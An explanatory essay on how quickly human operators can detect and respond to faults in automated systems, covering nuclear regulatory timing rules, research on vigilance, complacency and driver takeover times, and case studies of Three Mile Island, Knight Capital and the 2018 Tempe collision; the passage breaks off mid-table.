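Safety engineers credit an operator action when their accident analysis relies on someone performing it. If they assume the action happens too early, the plant may depend on a response that doesn't come in time. Assuming a very late action means the plant must stay safe without it for longer, which may require larger tanks or more automatic equipment.

The American nuclear industry wrote a standard for this, ANSI/ANS-58.8. According to *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions*, its 1984 edition gave designers simple timing rules for choosing between operator action and automatic protection. ANSI's *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994) specified the times that an action had to meet to receive credit. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *A Study of Time Response for Safety-Related Operator Actions*,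 set out its intervals, in which *n* is the number of separate manipulations:

| Frequency of the fault, per reactor | Minutes for diagnosis | Minutes for action | Total if *n* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least once in 10 years | 5 | 1 + *n* | 7 |
| Once in 10 to once in 100 years | 10 | 3 + *n* | 14 |
| Once in 100 to once in a million years | 20 | 5 + *n* | 26 |

Operators get more time for rarer faults. Lee and colleagues, who work for a Korean engineering company, wanted to use these intervals because Korean analyses assumed that operators did nothing for the first 30 minutes of any such event. Their example was a break in the letdown line, which draws coolant out of the reactor. Korean plants class this break as fairly frequent, which gives operators 7 minutes. The American plant they were modelled on classes it as infrequent, which gives 14. The change of category doubles the time,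 though the work may be the same. Lee and colleagues accept that the intervals would still need verifying for Korean plants.

The American Nuclear Society's standard for operator response times reportedly rests on simulator measurements and uses times that cover 95% of responses. But an early NRC document on the effort to write such a standard noted that the criteria acknowledged the lack of an adequate database. In *Proposed Resolution of Generic Issue B-17*, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (2000) recalled advising the NRC against relying on the 1994 edition because nobody had made its technical basis available for review. The committee still wanted to see an evaluation before the NRC endorsed it. The current edition, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), also covers methods for calculating, validating and tracking the times.

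Under ONR's rule, a plant should need no human intervention for about 30 minutes after a safety system starts. The rule exists to make designers provide systems that can cope alone while operators are most likely to make mistakes, just after an event begins, when many alarms are sounding and nobody yet understands the situation. ONR states that the figure does not come from an analysis of how long operators need.

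Suppose an alarm alerts the operators at minute 2 that the plant needs a safety system. They are ready to act by minute 14, and the action takes 5 minutes. Under ONR's rule, the analyst may not assume they begin before minute 32, so the action ends at minute 37. The design passes if the system has to start by minute 40, but fails if it has to start by minute 35, although the operators would probably have finished at minute 19. If it fails, the designer has to make the system automatic or give the plant more time, for instance with a larger supply of cooling water.

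Regulators count this time from different moments. ONR counts from when the operators receive the indication, and the Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association from the event. If the indication comes ten minutes after the event, operators have only 20 of the 30 minutes left under the association's rule. The International Atomic Energy Agency suggests 30 minutes for control room actions and 60 for work elsewhere in the plant, where someone has to walk to the equipment.

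ONR allows exceptions for simple tasks. For example, a crane driver is already paying attention to the load, has few faults to tell apart, and responds to all of them by stopping the crane, so an analyst may assume that the driver will respond in much less than half an hour.

For actions during a fire, the NRC relies on demonstration. Under its 2007 guide, an action is feasible if a crew can complete it in the time available, and reliable if different crews can do so repeatedly under varying conditions. One success in three attempts shows that an action is feasible but not that it is reliable. The timing includes fetching tools, travelling to the equipment and checking that the action worked. Even a realistic drill leaves out many of the difficulties of a real fire, such as smoke, a stiff handwheel, fire hoses across the corridor and a colleague who panics in breathing apparatus.

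To allow for this, the NRC searched for data on how much extra time a plant should have. It found none that applied, so in 2004 it convened a panel of six experts to estimate it. The panel's work suggested a factor of 2, so an action that took 15 minutes in a drill would need 30 minutes available. The guide includes the figure as an illustration and warns against treating it as a rule.

The caution is justified. The panel wanted high confidence that the probability of failure was low, and gave 1% as an example. If the drill takes the median response time and real response times have the lognormal spread of 0.8 used above, allowing twice the drill time leaves about 19% of responses late. The spread would have to be about 0.3 for only 1% to be late. Well-practised crews doing a simple task may be that consistent, but a plant would need more than one drill to confirm it.

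An analysis can misjudge either the time operators need or the time they have, as cases at two American nuclear plants show. NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997) describes a change at Salem Unit 2, where operators had to switch the emergency cooling pumps from a tank to recirculated water after a leak. The company allowed them 11.3 minutes. It lacked adequate evidence that this was enough in the worst case, when a valve failed to close automatically, because its simulator could not reproduce that failure. Its analysis also left out credible operator errors that could have slowed the work. At Prairie Island, the doubt was about the time available. A cooling water intake could not deliver its design flow, so the company planned for operators to shut off less important equipment after an earthquake. It assumed they would have time to do this because a canal that was not built to withstand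 earthquakes would last at least an hour. The NRC took enforcement action.

When a company proposes manual action in place of automatic action, the NRC therefore also asks what information will show the operators that they need to act, and how long they would take to recover from a mistake. It cites a rule from ANSI/ANS-58.8 that engineers may rely on an operator only where one wrong manipulation cannot take the plant beyond its design limits.

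### The cost of stopping too soon

An operator who responds quickly may respond wrongly. NRC's *Item B-17*, an early-1980s estimate of the value of more automation, assumed that trained operators fail about once in 100 demands in the stressful first period of an emergency and once in 1,000 later on, while automatic controls fail about once in 10,000. It described the uncertainties as very large, but the tenfold difference between the early and late operator failure rates matches ONR's reason for the 30-minute rule.

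ONR says operators may start a safety system before it starts automatically and may try to restore one that has failed, but they should not be able to switch off a system that is working correctly while the plant still needs it. Starting a system needlessly usually costs money, whereas stopping one too soon may remove the protection keeping the plant safe.

Draining the vat too soon wastes a good batch. Suppose the alarm has sounded and the probability *p* that the fault is real is 10%. Draining the vat costs *S* = £20,000, and an explosion would cost *H* = £5 million. If the operator had to choose now between draining the vat and ignoring the alarm, he should drain it, because ignoring the alarm has an expected cost of £500,000.

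But he may also be able to wait a minute for a reading that will settle the matter. Let *q* be the probability that, if the fault is real, the point of no return passes during that minute. Waiting is cheaper on average if

*pq*(*H* − *S*) < (1 − *p*)*S*.

The left side is the expected extra loss from waiting too long, and the right side is the expected saving from not draining a healthy vat. If *q* is 1%, the two sides are £4,980 and £18,000, so he should wait. At 5%, the left side rises to £24,900, so he should drain the vat at once. The two sides are equal when *q* is about 3.6%.

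This assumes that the reading will show whether the pump has failed. If the reading will be the same either way, waiting adds risk and saves nothing. The cost of the intervention also matters. If the operator can also prevent the explosion by cutting the feed to the vat, at a cost of £1,000 and without losing the batch, he should do so immediately, even at a *q* of 1%.

### An unknown point of no return

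An operator who knows the deadline can wait without risk until shortly before it. In the original example, opening the valve and waiting for the cold water took eight minutes in total, so he could decide as late as 12:22 and still cool the vat by 12:30. With response times as variable as those above, he would be wise to decide much earlier.

If nobody knows the deadline, we can't say whether the operator has enough time, only how much risk each minute adds. Suppose a real fault has a 1% chance of passing the point of no return in each minute. A 28-minute response would then come too late about 25% of the time. Saving two minutes at any stage reduces this to about 23%, so the time saved by the new button helps as much as the same time saved by a better alarm.

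More often, an analyst has only a rough estimate of the deadline. Suppose the 10-minute window in the earlier example is only a median, and the true window varies lognormally with a spread of 0.5. The proportion of late responses then rises from 13% to about 17%, although the typical window and the typical response have not changed.

The NRC's fire guide deals with this uncertainty by assuming the worst. An analyst may assume that the fire disables everything in a room immediately and that the alarm is slow to detect it. The worst moment for a failure varies by equipment, so the analyst has to find it for each piece and set the deadline from that. Losing the water that feeds a plant's steam generators is generally worse early, while losing a diesel generator's cooling water is worse after the generator has been running under load, because it may then fail within 3 minutes.

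If operators can't meet a deadline based on a worst-case estimate, the guide allows the plant to use a more realistic estimate instead. That is reasonable where the original assumptions were extreme, but it gives the plant a motive to question its deadlines only when its operators miss them. The guide also says that when the task is complicated and only tens of minutes are available, a yes-or-no judgement about whether operators can meet the deadline may not be possible.

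## The operator who watches instead of acting

The time an operator needs to respond to a fault depends partly on what they were doing when it began. Suppose the cooling pumps fail on two identical vats. One operator has been adjusting the cooling by hand, so he notices at the next turn of the valve that the temperature no longer responds. The other has spent the morning watching an automatic controller do the same job. She has to notice the failure, recall how the cooling works and find out what the controller has been doing before she can choose a remedy. Automating a task therefore tends to make operators slower to detect and diagnose the faults that the machine can't handle.

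### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic explanation in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers may automate a plant because they consider its operators unreliable, but they still leave the operators whatever tasks they cannot work out how to automate. The operator must watch the automatic equipment and take over when something goes wrong. The process is probably behaving oddly by then and needs unusual actions, so the operator ought to be more skilled than average, but automation has taken away the everyday work that kept them skilled.

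Manual skill fades first in its finer points, such as how far to turn a control and when. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a beginner makes it swing around the target. After a few years of only watching, an experienced operator may perform like a beginner again. When the process swings, they also can't easily tell whether the cause is a fault in the process or their own clumsy correction.

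Knowledge of the process also fades, because people remember best what they use often. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations of operators would not have.

An operator also needs a current picture of the process, including what they have already predicted and decided about it. Operators of manual plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build this picture. The total time available for the vat was 30 minutes. An operator who has to act sooner has only minimal information to go on.

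A company installs a computer because it can decide faster and weigh more factors than a person, but then asks a person to check the computer's decisions. The person can't follow the calculation as it happens, and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Making operators keep a log doesn't guarantee attention, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators switched the process to manual.

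Automation can still make a plant safer overall, even if its operators become worse at handling faults. Suppose a plant has 50 faults a year and its operators mishandle 5% of them, or 2.5 a year. A new controller then deals with 48 of the 50. The operators face only the two hardest faults and, being out of practice, mishandle 30% of them. Their failure rate is six times what it was, but the plant now has 0.6 failures a year instead of 2.5. It is still dangerous to assume that the operators will handle the two remaining faults as reliably as they handled the original 50.

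### Watching for rare events

Bainbridge claimed that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. She relied on work by the psychologist Norman Mackworth. In the 1940s, the Royal Air Force had asked him to study the problem in radar operators, who had to watch a screen for hours for a faint spot of light.

Mackworth imitated this with a clock-like dial. A pointer moved round it in equal steps, one a second, but occasionally made a double step, 12 times in every half hour. Participants watched for two hours and reported each double step. They missed about 16% in the first half hour and about 26% in the second, and did slightly worse after that.

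These figures show a decline, but they don't support Bainbridge's word "impossible", because people still caught nearly three quarters of the signals after two hours. Missing about a quarter is still a serious problem for a plant that depends on one person noticing one fault. So is missing one in six, as the watchers did at the start, when they were fresh.

A watcher may miss more signals because they have become less able to tell a double step from a single one, or because they have become more reluctant to report a double step. Greater reluctance is like raising the threshold on an alarm, which reduces false alarms but increases misses. It can be sensible, because someone who has learned that signals are rare has reason to demand stronger evidence before reporting one.

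People in Mackworth's experiments did better with shorter watches, breaks and feedback on their performance, and for a time with amphetamines. Bainbridge proposed having an automatic audible alarm do the watching instead, which leaves the question of who will notice when the alarm stops working.

### Complacency

People also stop checking a machine because it has been right so far. Researchers call this complacency. They distinguish it from automation bias, the tendency to follow a decision aid's advice, or to assume nothing is wrong when it gives no alert, without looking at other evidence.

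Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on both. Complacency appeared when manual tasks competed with the automated one for people's attention. It affected experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not remove it.

In the standard experiment, from 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people steer a target and manage fuel on a screen while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. The system sometimes missed a fault, which the participants had to catch. When its reliability stayed constant, they caught about a third of the faults it missed. When its reliability alternated between high and low, they caught about four fifths. People who had only the gauges to watch did well, so the difficulty was in dividing attention.

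It is less clear that all of this is complacency. The psychologist Neville Moray objected that a person with other work to do should look less often at a reliable machine, and will sometimes miss a fault even when dividing attention as well as possible. To show complacency, an experimenter needs a standard for how often people should look and evidence that they looked less often than that.

### Losing the thread

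A person can watch attentively and still respond slowly. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, tested this with a navigation task. An expert system, a program that draws conclusions from stored rules, made a share of the decisions that varied by participant from none to all. The system then failed, and participants had to decide alone.

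Endsley and Kiris measured situation awareness, which means noticing the relevant facts, understanding what they imply and foreseeing what will happen next. Participants with low situation awareness took longer to decide after the failure. Under full automation, people noticed the facts about as well as the others but understood them less well. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was that people passively received answers instead of working them out. If so, telling operators to watch more closely will do little good, because the participants were already noticing the facts.

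### Drivers resuming control

The largest body of measurements comes from driving. The driver of a partially automated car must watch the road the whole time, while the driver of a conditionally automated car may read or watch a film until the car issues a takeover request. The time budget is the interval between that request and the moment the car reaches its limit, such as an obstacle in the lane. Schwarz, writing on the timing of such requests, cites evidence that drivers react significantly more slowly to a critical event when they must take over from automation than when they are already driving.

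*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. The studies yielded 520 average takeover times, each measured from the takeover request, or from the event itself, to the driver's first intervention. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The slowest came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, which gave drivers little reason to hurry.

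Comparisons within the same study show what made the difference:

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Holding a device such as a phone | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Doing a visual task with the hands free, instead of no task | 0.29 seconds slower |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 second faster |
| A request instead of none | 0.58 seconds faster |
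| A sound instead of only a visual signal | 1.41 seconds faster (five or fewer studies) |

The time budget has a large effect on takeover time because drivers use any extra time to check the mirrors or sit up properly. A short takeover time therefore does not prove that the takeover was safe, since the driver may have been startled into braking hard.

Zhang and colleagues warn that their averages cannot show what time budget is safe, because the slowest drivers cause the crashes. Averages and spreads rose together, with a correlation of 0.82, so conditions that slowed the typical driver also tended to produce more very slow drivers. Some studies left out drivers who never responded, which makes the averages too low.

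### Hands on the wheel and control regained

Researchers define a takeover in different ways. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) note that some researchers measure takeover time up to the moment the driver puts their hands back on the wheel or presses a button. This movement may be little more than a reflex, and its timing varies little between situations. Liang and colleagues prefer to measure up to the driver's first conscious input, which researchers generally take to be a steering angle above 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than 10% down.

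A driver can make a first input before having the car under control. In *Evolution mechanism and progressive reshaping model of driving behaviors*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 15 drivers take over in a simulator and steer round an obstacle. They hardly steered for about the first second, then overshot between roughly 2 and 6 seconds, and their steering settled after that. They looked over the mirrors and the road before fixing on one area, and some began to steer before they had finished looking.

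The overshoot resembles Bainbridge's prediction that an operator who takes over may make the process oscillate. But any driver would have had to swerve around the obstacle, so some of the variation in steering would have appeared regardless. The stages are also based mainly on the records of three drivers, whom the researchers picked as examples.

Other measurements give much longer times. Schwarz cites data suggesting that after a highly automated drive, people may need about 15 seconds to take back control, and up to 40 seconds before the car is fully stable. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car covers 76 metres in 2.72 seconds, 167 metres in 6 seconds and 1.1 kilometres in 40 seconds. A designer who allowed only 76 metres for a takeover would leave just enough distance for the driver to start steering, possibly in the wrong direction.

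Some cars on the road give far less warning than any of these times. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) tested two real cars in situations beyond what their systems could handle. One issued its takeover request an average of 0.56 seconds before it left the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. The paper compares these times with the 2.72-second average, which it wrongly describes as the minimum a driver needs to take over safely. Both cars fall short of even this lenient standard, and a driver who waited for the request would still be looking up when the car left the lane.

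Drivers also differ in ability. In *Highly automated driving* (2025), working memory was the main predictor of who took over without a collision, followed by hand-eye coordination and driving experience. This fits Bainbridge's view that a person taking over has to build a picture of the situation and hold it in mind. Drivers who were better at holding back an impulse had more collisions, perhaps because hesitation delayed their response, but this is only a correlation.

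### How often to look

Moray's objection to the word "complacency" required a standard for how often a person should look at an instrument. John Senders, an American engineer and psychologist, proposed one in the 1950s and 1960s, borrowing it from communication theory. If a gauge never swings faster than *W* cycles a second, an observer can reconstruct its whole movement from 2*W* readings a second. An observer should therefore look every 20 seconds at a gauge whose fastest cycle takes 40 seconds.

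Looks also take time. If a look at gauge *i* lasts *d*ᵢ seconds, one person can keep up only if

2*W*₁*d*₁ + 2*W*₂*d*₂ + … ≤ 1.

Suppose an operator has three gauges, whose fastest swings take 4, 10 and 40 seconds. The operator must look at them 0.5, 0.2 and 0.05 times a second, or 0.75 times in all. If each look takes 0.8 seconds, including the movement of the eyes, the operator spends 60% of the time looking. Adding a fourth gauge as fast as the first would bring this to 100%. It would take ten gauges as slow as the third to add as much, so the number of gauges matters less than how fast they move.

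Senders measured the eye movements of people watching a bank of dials and found that they did look more often at the faster ones. But they looked at the slow dials more than the theory required, and at the fast dials less. In 2018, Yke Bauke Eisma, Christopher Cabrall and Joost de Winter repeated the experiment with 86 people and got very similar results. They also found that people look at a dial at varying intervals, and are more likely to look when they last saw its pointer near the limit or moving towards it.

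This is better than the simple theory in one respect. An operator who only has to know whether a gauge will cross a limit doesn't need to follow its every movement, and can safely leave it unwatched while it is far from the limit and changing slowly. The strategy fails when a gauge that has been steady for months suddenly starts to move.

### One person and many machines

For a sudden fault, the longest safe gap between checks depends on the deadline and how long the response takes. The vat's operator had 30 minutes, and the steps after detection took 20, including 6 for the cold water to work. If a glance at the flow gauge immediately reveals a failed pump, the operator must check it at least every 10 minutes. At one minute per check, it seems one person could watch ten vats.

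That number leaves the operator no time to deal with failures. Once they find a failed pump, they spend 14 minutes diagnosing the fault, deciding what to do and doing it. If a pump on a second vat fails one minute into this, they discover it 13 minutes late and need another 20 minutes. The total is 33 minutes, which is too long to stop the second vat from bursting. Two independent pumps that each fail once a year will hardly ever fail this close together. But a power cut stops all ten pumps at once, and an operator who could comfortably manage ten vats that fail independently may save only one.

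Machines that often need help impose a tighter limit. Researchers in robotics use the term "fan-out" for the number of robots one person can run. If a robot works alone for a time *N* and then needs help for a time *I*, the fan-out is at most

(*N* + *I*)/*I*.

If a delivery robot runs for 55 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of help, one person can handle at most (55 + 5)/5 = 12 robots, and only if the person is busy every minute and the robots need help in turn. If they need help at random times, some have to wait even when the person has far fewer of them. With six robots, the person is busy about half the time, and during any 5-minute job there is roughly a one-in-three chance that another robot will need help. Waiting is tolerable if the robot stands still on the pavement, but dangerous if it keeps moving. The same arithmetic applies to one person answering several AI agents.

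The formula assumes that the operator can switch from one machine to the next without a pause. But the operator may have to work out what each machine has been doing before acting on it, which lengthens *I*. If every job took 8 minutes instead of 5, the fan-out would fall from 12 to about 8.

### Keeping the operator involved

One remedy is to automate less. Endsley and Kiris found that how much situation awareness operators lost depended largely on their level of control. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and David Kaber separately varied who monitored the displays, who proposed options, who chose among them and who carried out the choice. When the computer carried out the actions, people performed best in normal operation but recovered worst from a failure.

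Designers have often concluded that a medium degree of automation is the best compromise. According to *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, few studies had tested this systematically, and their results were mixed. A later analysis of 18 experiments by Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues (2014) found that more automation improved routine performance and reduced workload but worsened performance after a failure. This harm was most likely when the automation chose the action as well as informing the operator. A company that returned that choice to the operator would therefore get better recovery from failures but poorer routine performance.

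Doing more by hand is not always better in an emergency. Bainbridge cites an experiment in which people controlled a single loop better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. In another experiment, pilots planned further ahead during an emergency when the autopilot was flying, presumably because it left them free to think.

Operators can instead take the controls from time to time. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in each shift, or simulator practice where that was impossible. In 1996, Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Molloy tested the idea with the engine-gauge task. All the groups caught few of the automation's failures in the first 40 minutes. Some participants then did the task manually for 10 minutes before the automation resumed. Afterwards, they caught significantly more failures than those who had never taken over.

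Bainbridge pointed out that manual practice has a limit. An operator who runs the vat for half an hour on a normal day learns only how it normally behaves. Simulators can add rare faults, but only those someone has thought of, so trainers have to teach general problem-solving strategies. The most reliable systems, which hardly ever need a person, may therefore require the most spending on training.

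Better displays can help the watcher without giving them more to do, for instance by showing the controller's corrections as well as their result. Suppose scale builds up in the vat's cooling pipe, and the controller compensates by opening the valve 10 percentage points further every hour, from half open at eight in the morning to fully open at one in the afternoon. The temperature stays level until one o'clock and then starts to climb, and only then does an operator who sees just the temperature learn of the trouble. If the display also shows the valve's position over time, the operator can see by ten o'clock that it has moved from 50% to 70%, and work out that it will be fully open in about three hours.

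Bobbie Seppelt and John Lee tested a display of this kind in a driving simulator in 2007. The drivers used adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead but has limited braking force. The display showed continuously how the gap and the closing speed were changing. When the traffic braked harder than the system could, none of the drivers with the display crashed, and they braked sooner and more consistently than those without it. They also switched the system off when they saw it nearing its limits.

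A display of what the machine will do next lets the operator object before it acts, but only if the action is already determined and the operator has time to read the display. Bainbridge also pointed out that a person can check a computer's decisions in detail only if the computer makes them by methods and at a pace that the person can follow, which may mean using a less efficient method.

The simplest remedy is to warn the operator earlier. Zhang and colleagues describe a review in which the most common time budgets were 3, 4, 6 and 7 seconds, and the average takeover times were 1.14, 2.05, 2.69 and 3.04 seconds respectively. Drivers given 7 seconds instead of 3 thus used about half of the extra time to respond, and the time left over rose from 1.9 to 4 seconds. According to another review, anything under 7 seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver, and according to a third, 10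 seconds seems adequate.

A warning can also come too early. Liang and colleagues found that results improve as the time budget grows beyond what the driver needs, but get worse when it is unnecessarily long. Drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues therefore propose that the car predict how long each driver will need and add a buffer. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) examines how long a buffer drivers prefer. If a driver with a phone in their hand needs 6 seconds and the buffer is 4, the car has to identify its limit 10 seconds before reaching it. If the sensors detect the limit only 3 seconds ahead, changing the buffer doesn't help.

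### From the laboratory to trained crews

Most of these experiments used students or ordinary drivers, in simulators, with nothing at stake. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, which took an average of 1.14 seconds. Manufacturers' test drivers are presumably watching the road and expecting trouble, so we can learn little about owners reading in their cars by comparing this average with 2.72 seconds. A trained person can still fail at the job, as the safety driver did in the fatal Tempe collision of 2018.

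Professional skill may also fade less evenly than Bainbridge expected. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even though many seldom practised doing so. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without the map display, working out the next step and recognising a failed instrument. Operators use these skills for diagnosis, and some hands-on flying would not necessarily restore them.

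An experiment can be unrealistic even when its participants are professionals. The U.S. Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory tested adaptive automation, which does more or less depending on the operator's workload, on 24 qualified Army aviators. They worked on computer tasks that stand in for the demands of flying, with no crew to consult and no aircraft at risk.

Laboratory studies may also overestimate how well people perform as watchers. An experimenter who has a participant for two hours needs several failures in that time to collect data, whereas an operator at a reliable plant may see only one serious failure in a career. In 92 of the 129 driving studies, participants went through more than one condition, and drivers were a second faster at their second takeover than at their first. The published averages therefore include many drivers who had just practised, whereas a critical takeover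 on the road may be the driver's first.

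## Cases of late, early and withheld intervention

Accidents show how people intervene in unplanned faults. In 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and the reactor lost cooling water for over two hours. In 2012 Knight Capital, an American brokerage firm, sent millions of unwanted orders to the stock market. In 2018 an automated test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its operator was looking down. In a near miss in 1983, a Soviet warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the duty officer decided not to believe it.

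An intervention can fail at five points. The sensors may miss the fault (sensing), or the reading may not reach the operator (transmission). The operator may be looking elsewhere (attention), may misunderstand what is wrong (diagnosis), or may lack the permission or instructions to act (authority).

| | Three Mile Island | Knight Capital | Tempe | Soviet alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault begins | Valve sticks open soon after 4:00 a.m. | Update misses one server, days earlier; bad trading starts at 9:30 a.m. | Software misjudges a pedestrian's path from 5.6 seconds before impact | Satellite mistakes sunlight for a launch |
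| Data that exist | Instruments that conflict with a closed valve | Error e-mails from 8:01 a.m. | Radar and laser readings from 5.6 seconds | Satellite reports, with radar able to check them minutes later |
| What reaches the operator | A misleading light and over 100 alarms | At 9:30, a large and unexplained position | A sound 0.2 seconds before impact | A warning of five missiles |
| Someone acts | Cuts the emergency cooling; the leak runs for over 2 hours | Stops the orders after about 45 minutes | Steers 0.02 seconds before impact | Judges the alarm false |
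| What would have sufficed | Leaving the emergency pumps alone | Fixing the server before 9:30, or disconnecting it soon after | Full braking more than about a second before impact | Doing nothing |

### Three Mile Island

The Three Mile Island accident began at 4:00 a.m. on 28 March, according to *An extremely small malfunction ... and then something terrible happened* (Kemeny, 1979). John Kemeny chaired the US presidential commission that investigated the accident. Three Mile Island Alert's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island* describes the first seconds. The pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped, so the generators no longer carried enough heat away from the reactor. The reactor's cooling water grew hotter and expanded, which raised the pressure in the pressurizer, a tank with water at the bottom and steam at the top. A relief valve above the tank then opened.

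Up to this point the plant had worked as its designers intended. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, the valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open and cooling water escaped. A light in the control room showed only that the signal to close the valve had been sent, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Wiener's signalman could avoid this mistake because his telltales showed the actual position of the points.

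The plant's emergency pumps then started automatically and sent in 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The operators cut this to less than 100 because they had learned to keep the water in the pressurizer at a set level, and they feared that the whole system was filling up. Much of the reactor core was uncovered for long periods and suffered severe damage.

The water level misled the operators because they used a measurement of the tank to judge the whole cooling system. With the valve at the top of the tank open, the level could rise while the system was losing water. The gauge worked, but the operators could not tell from it alone how much water covered the core. They could have recognized the leak from the falling pressure and rising level if someone had taught them what the combination meant.

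The commission concluded that the core would not have been damaged if the operators had left the emergency pumps alone, even with the valve stuck open. The automatic equipment had intervened in time, but the operators reversed the intervention because they had misdiagnosed the fault. ONR's rule that operators should not be able to switch off a safety system the plant still needs is meant to prevent this kind of error.

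The operators also faced over 100 alarms early in the accident, and the control room had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. If an operator needed five seconds to read and judge each alarm, 100 would take more than eight minutes. The printer that listed the alarms fell more than an hour behind events and at one point jammed. Several instruments went off their scales, and some important indicators were on the back of the control panel.

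Sensing, transmission and diagnosis all failed, although the operators were paying attention. Acting faster would not have helped, because they believed that the plant had too much water. With a sensor on the relief valve itself, they would probably have ended the leak sooner by closing the block valve, a second valve in the same line. But the emergency procedure for a stuck relief valve did not state that the leak would continue until they closed the block valve. According to the overview in the NRC's copy of the commission's report, the training simulator could not reproduce the conditions the operators faced.

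The same kind of valve had stuck open in September 1977 at Davis-Besse, another plant with a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. The operators there also interfered with the emergency pumps because the level was rising, but someone closed the block valve after about 20 minutes and the incident had no serious consequences. However, Davis-Besse was running at only 9% power, and a Babcock & Wilcox engineer wrote afterwards that at full power the same event would quite possibly have uncovered the core. The incident therefore does not prove that closing the valve after 20 minutes would have been soon enough at Three Mile Island.

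### Knight Capital

The fullest account of Knight's failure is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

Knight's order router filled each customer's order by sending smaller orders to the exchanges. The router still contained an old function, Power Peg, that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares already traded and stopped sending orders when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. Without the count, Power Peg was an open loop that would keep sending orders no matter how many had been filled.

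From 27 July 2012, Knight installed new software on the router's eight servers in stages, but a technician missed one. The new software reused the setting that had once activated Power Peg. On 1 August, orders with this setting triggered the new software on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but the router did not receive this information.

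Power Peg processed 212 customer orders that morning. In about 45 minutes the router turned them into 4 million trades, roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and short positions of about $3.15 billion in others, and lost more than $460 million.

The first sign had come an hour and a half earlier, at about 8:01 a.m., when some orders for trading before the market opened led an internal system to start sending e-mails that named the router and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 to a group of staff before 9:30. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally did not review them. When the SEC announced the charges, it said the e-mails had given Knight an opportunity to fix the problem before the market opened.

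The opportunity to intervene was real, but anyone reading the e-mail would also have had to know what Power Peg was, nine years after Knight stopped using it, and then compare the software on eight servers. An hour and a half seems enough for a technician who took the message seriously to do this, but nobody tested it.

Almost as soon as the market opened, Knight's senior staff noticed a large position building up in one account. They could not tell where it came from, since the account collected positions from several sources. Their monitoring program lagged when trading was heavy, raised no alarms and did not display account limits. This account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the orders. The unwanted positions reached $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, an average of about $2.5 million a second. At that rate, the account would have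 passed its limit in less than one second.

The technology staff then looked for the cause while the router went on trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working. Customers' orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too. The fix made the problem worse, as it did for the apprentice in Wiener's story, who broke the broom and got two.

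Knight's staff could have stopped the losses by disconnecting the router, even without knowing the cause. The SEC found that Knight had given them no clear guidance on when to do this. Disconnecting the router would have held up customers' orders, and it handled at least 1% of all trading in American listed shares. But if the losses built up evenly, disconnecting it after five minutes would have limited them to about $51 million.

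At Knight the sensing was adequate, but transmission failed before the market opened, and diagnosis and authority failed afterwards. Working faster with the same information might have done harm, since staff could have removed the good software sooner. A written rule to disconnect first and investigate later would have saved most of the money, and an automatic limit on the router could have saved nearly all of it. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for certain strategies in one of its trading groups. In November 2010, six months after that year's stock-market crash, the SEC had adopted a rule requiring brokers to control such risks.

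### The Tempe collision

On the night of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo that Uber was using to test an automated driving system on public roads in Tempe struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking across the road with a bicycle. The car's only operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs the sequence, which took less than six seconds, from the car's records and cameras.

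| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 | Vasquez looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.6 | The classification changes repeatedly between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle |
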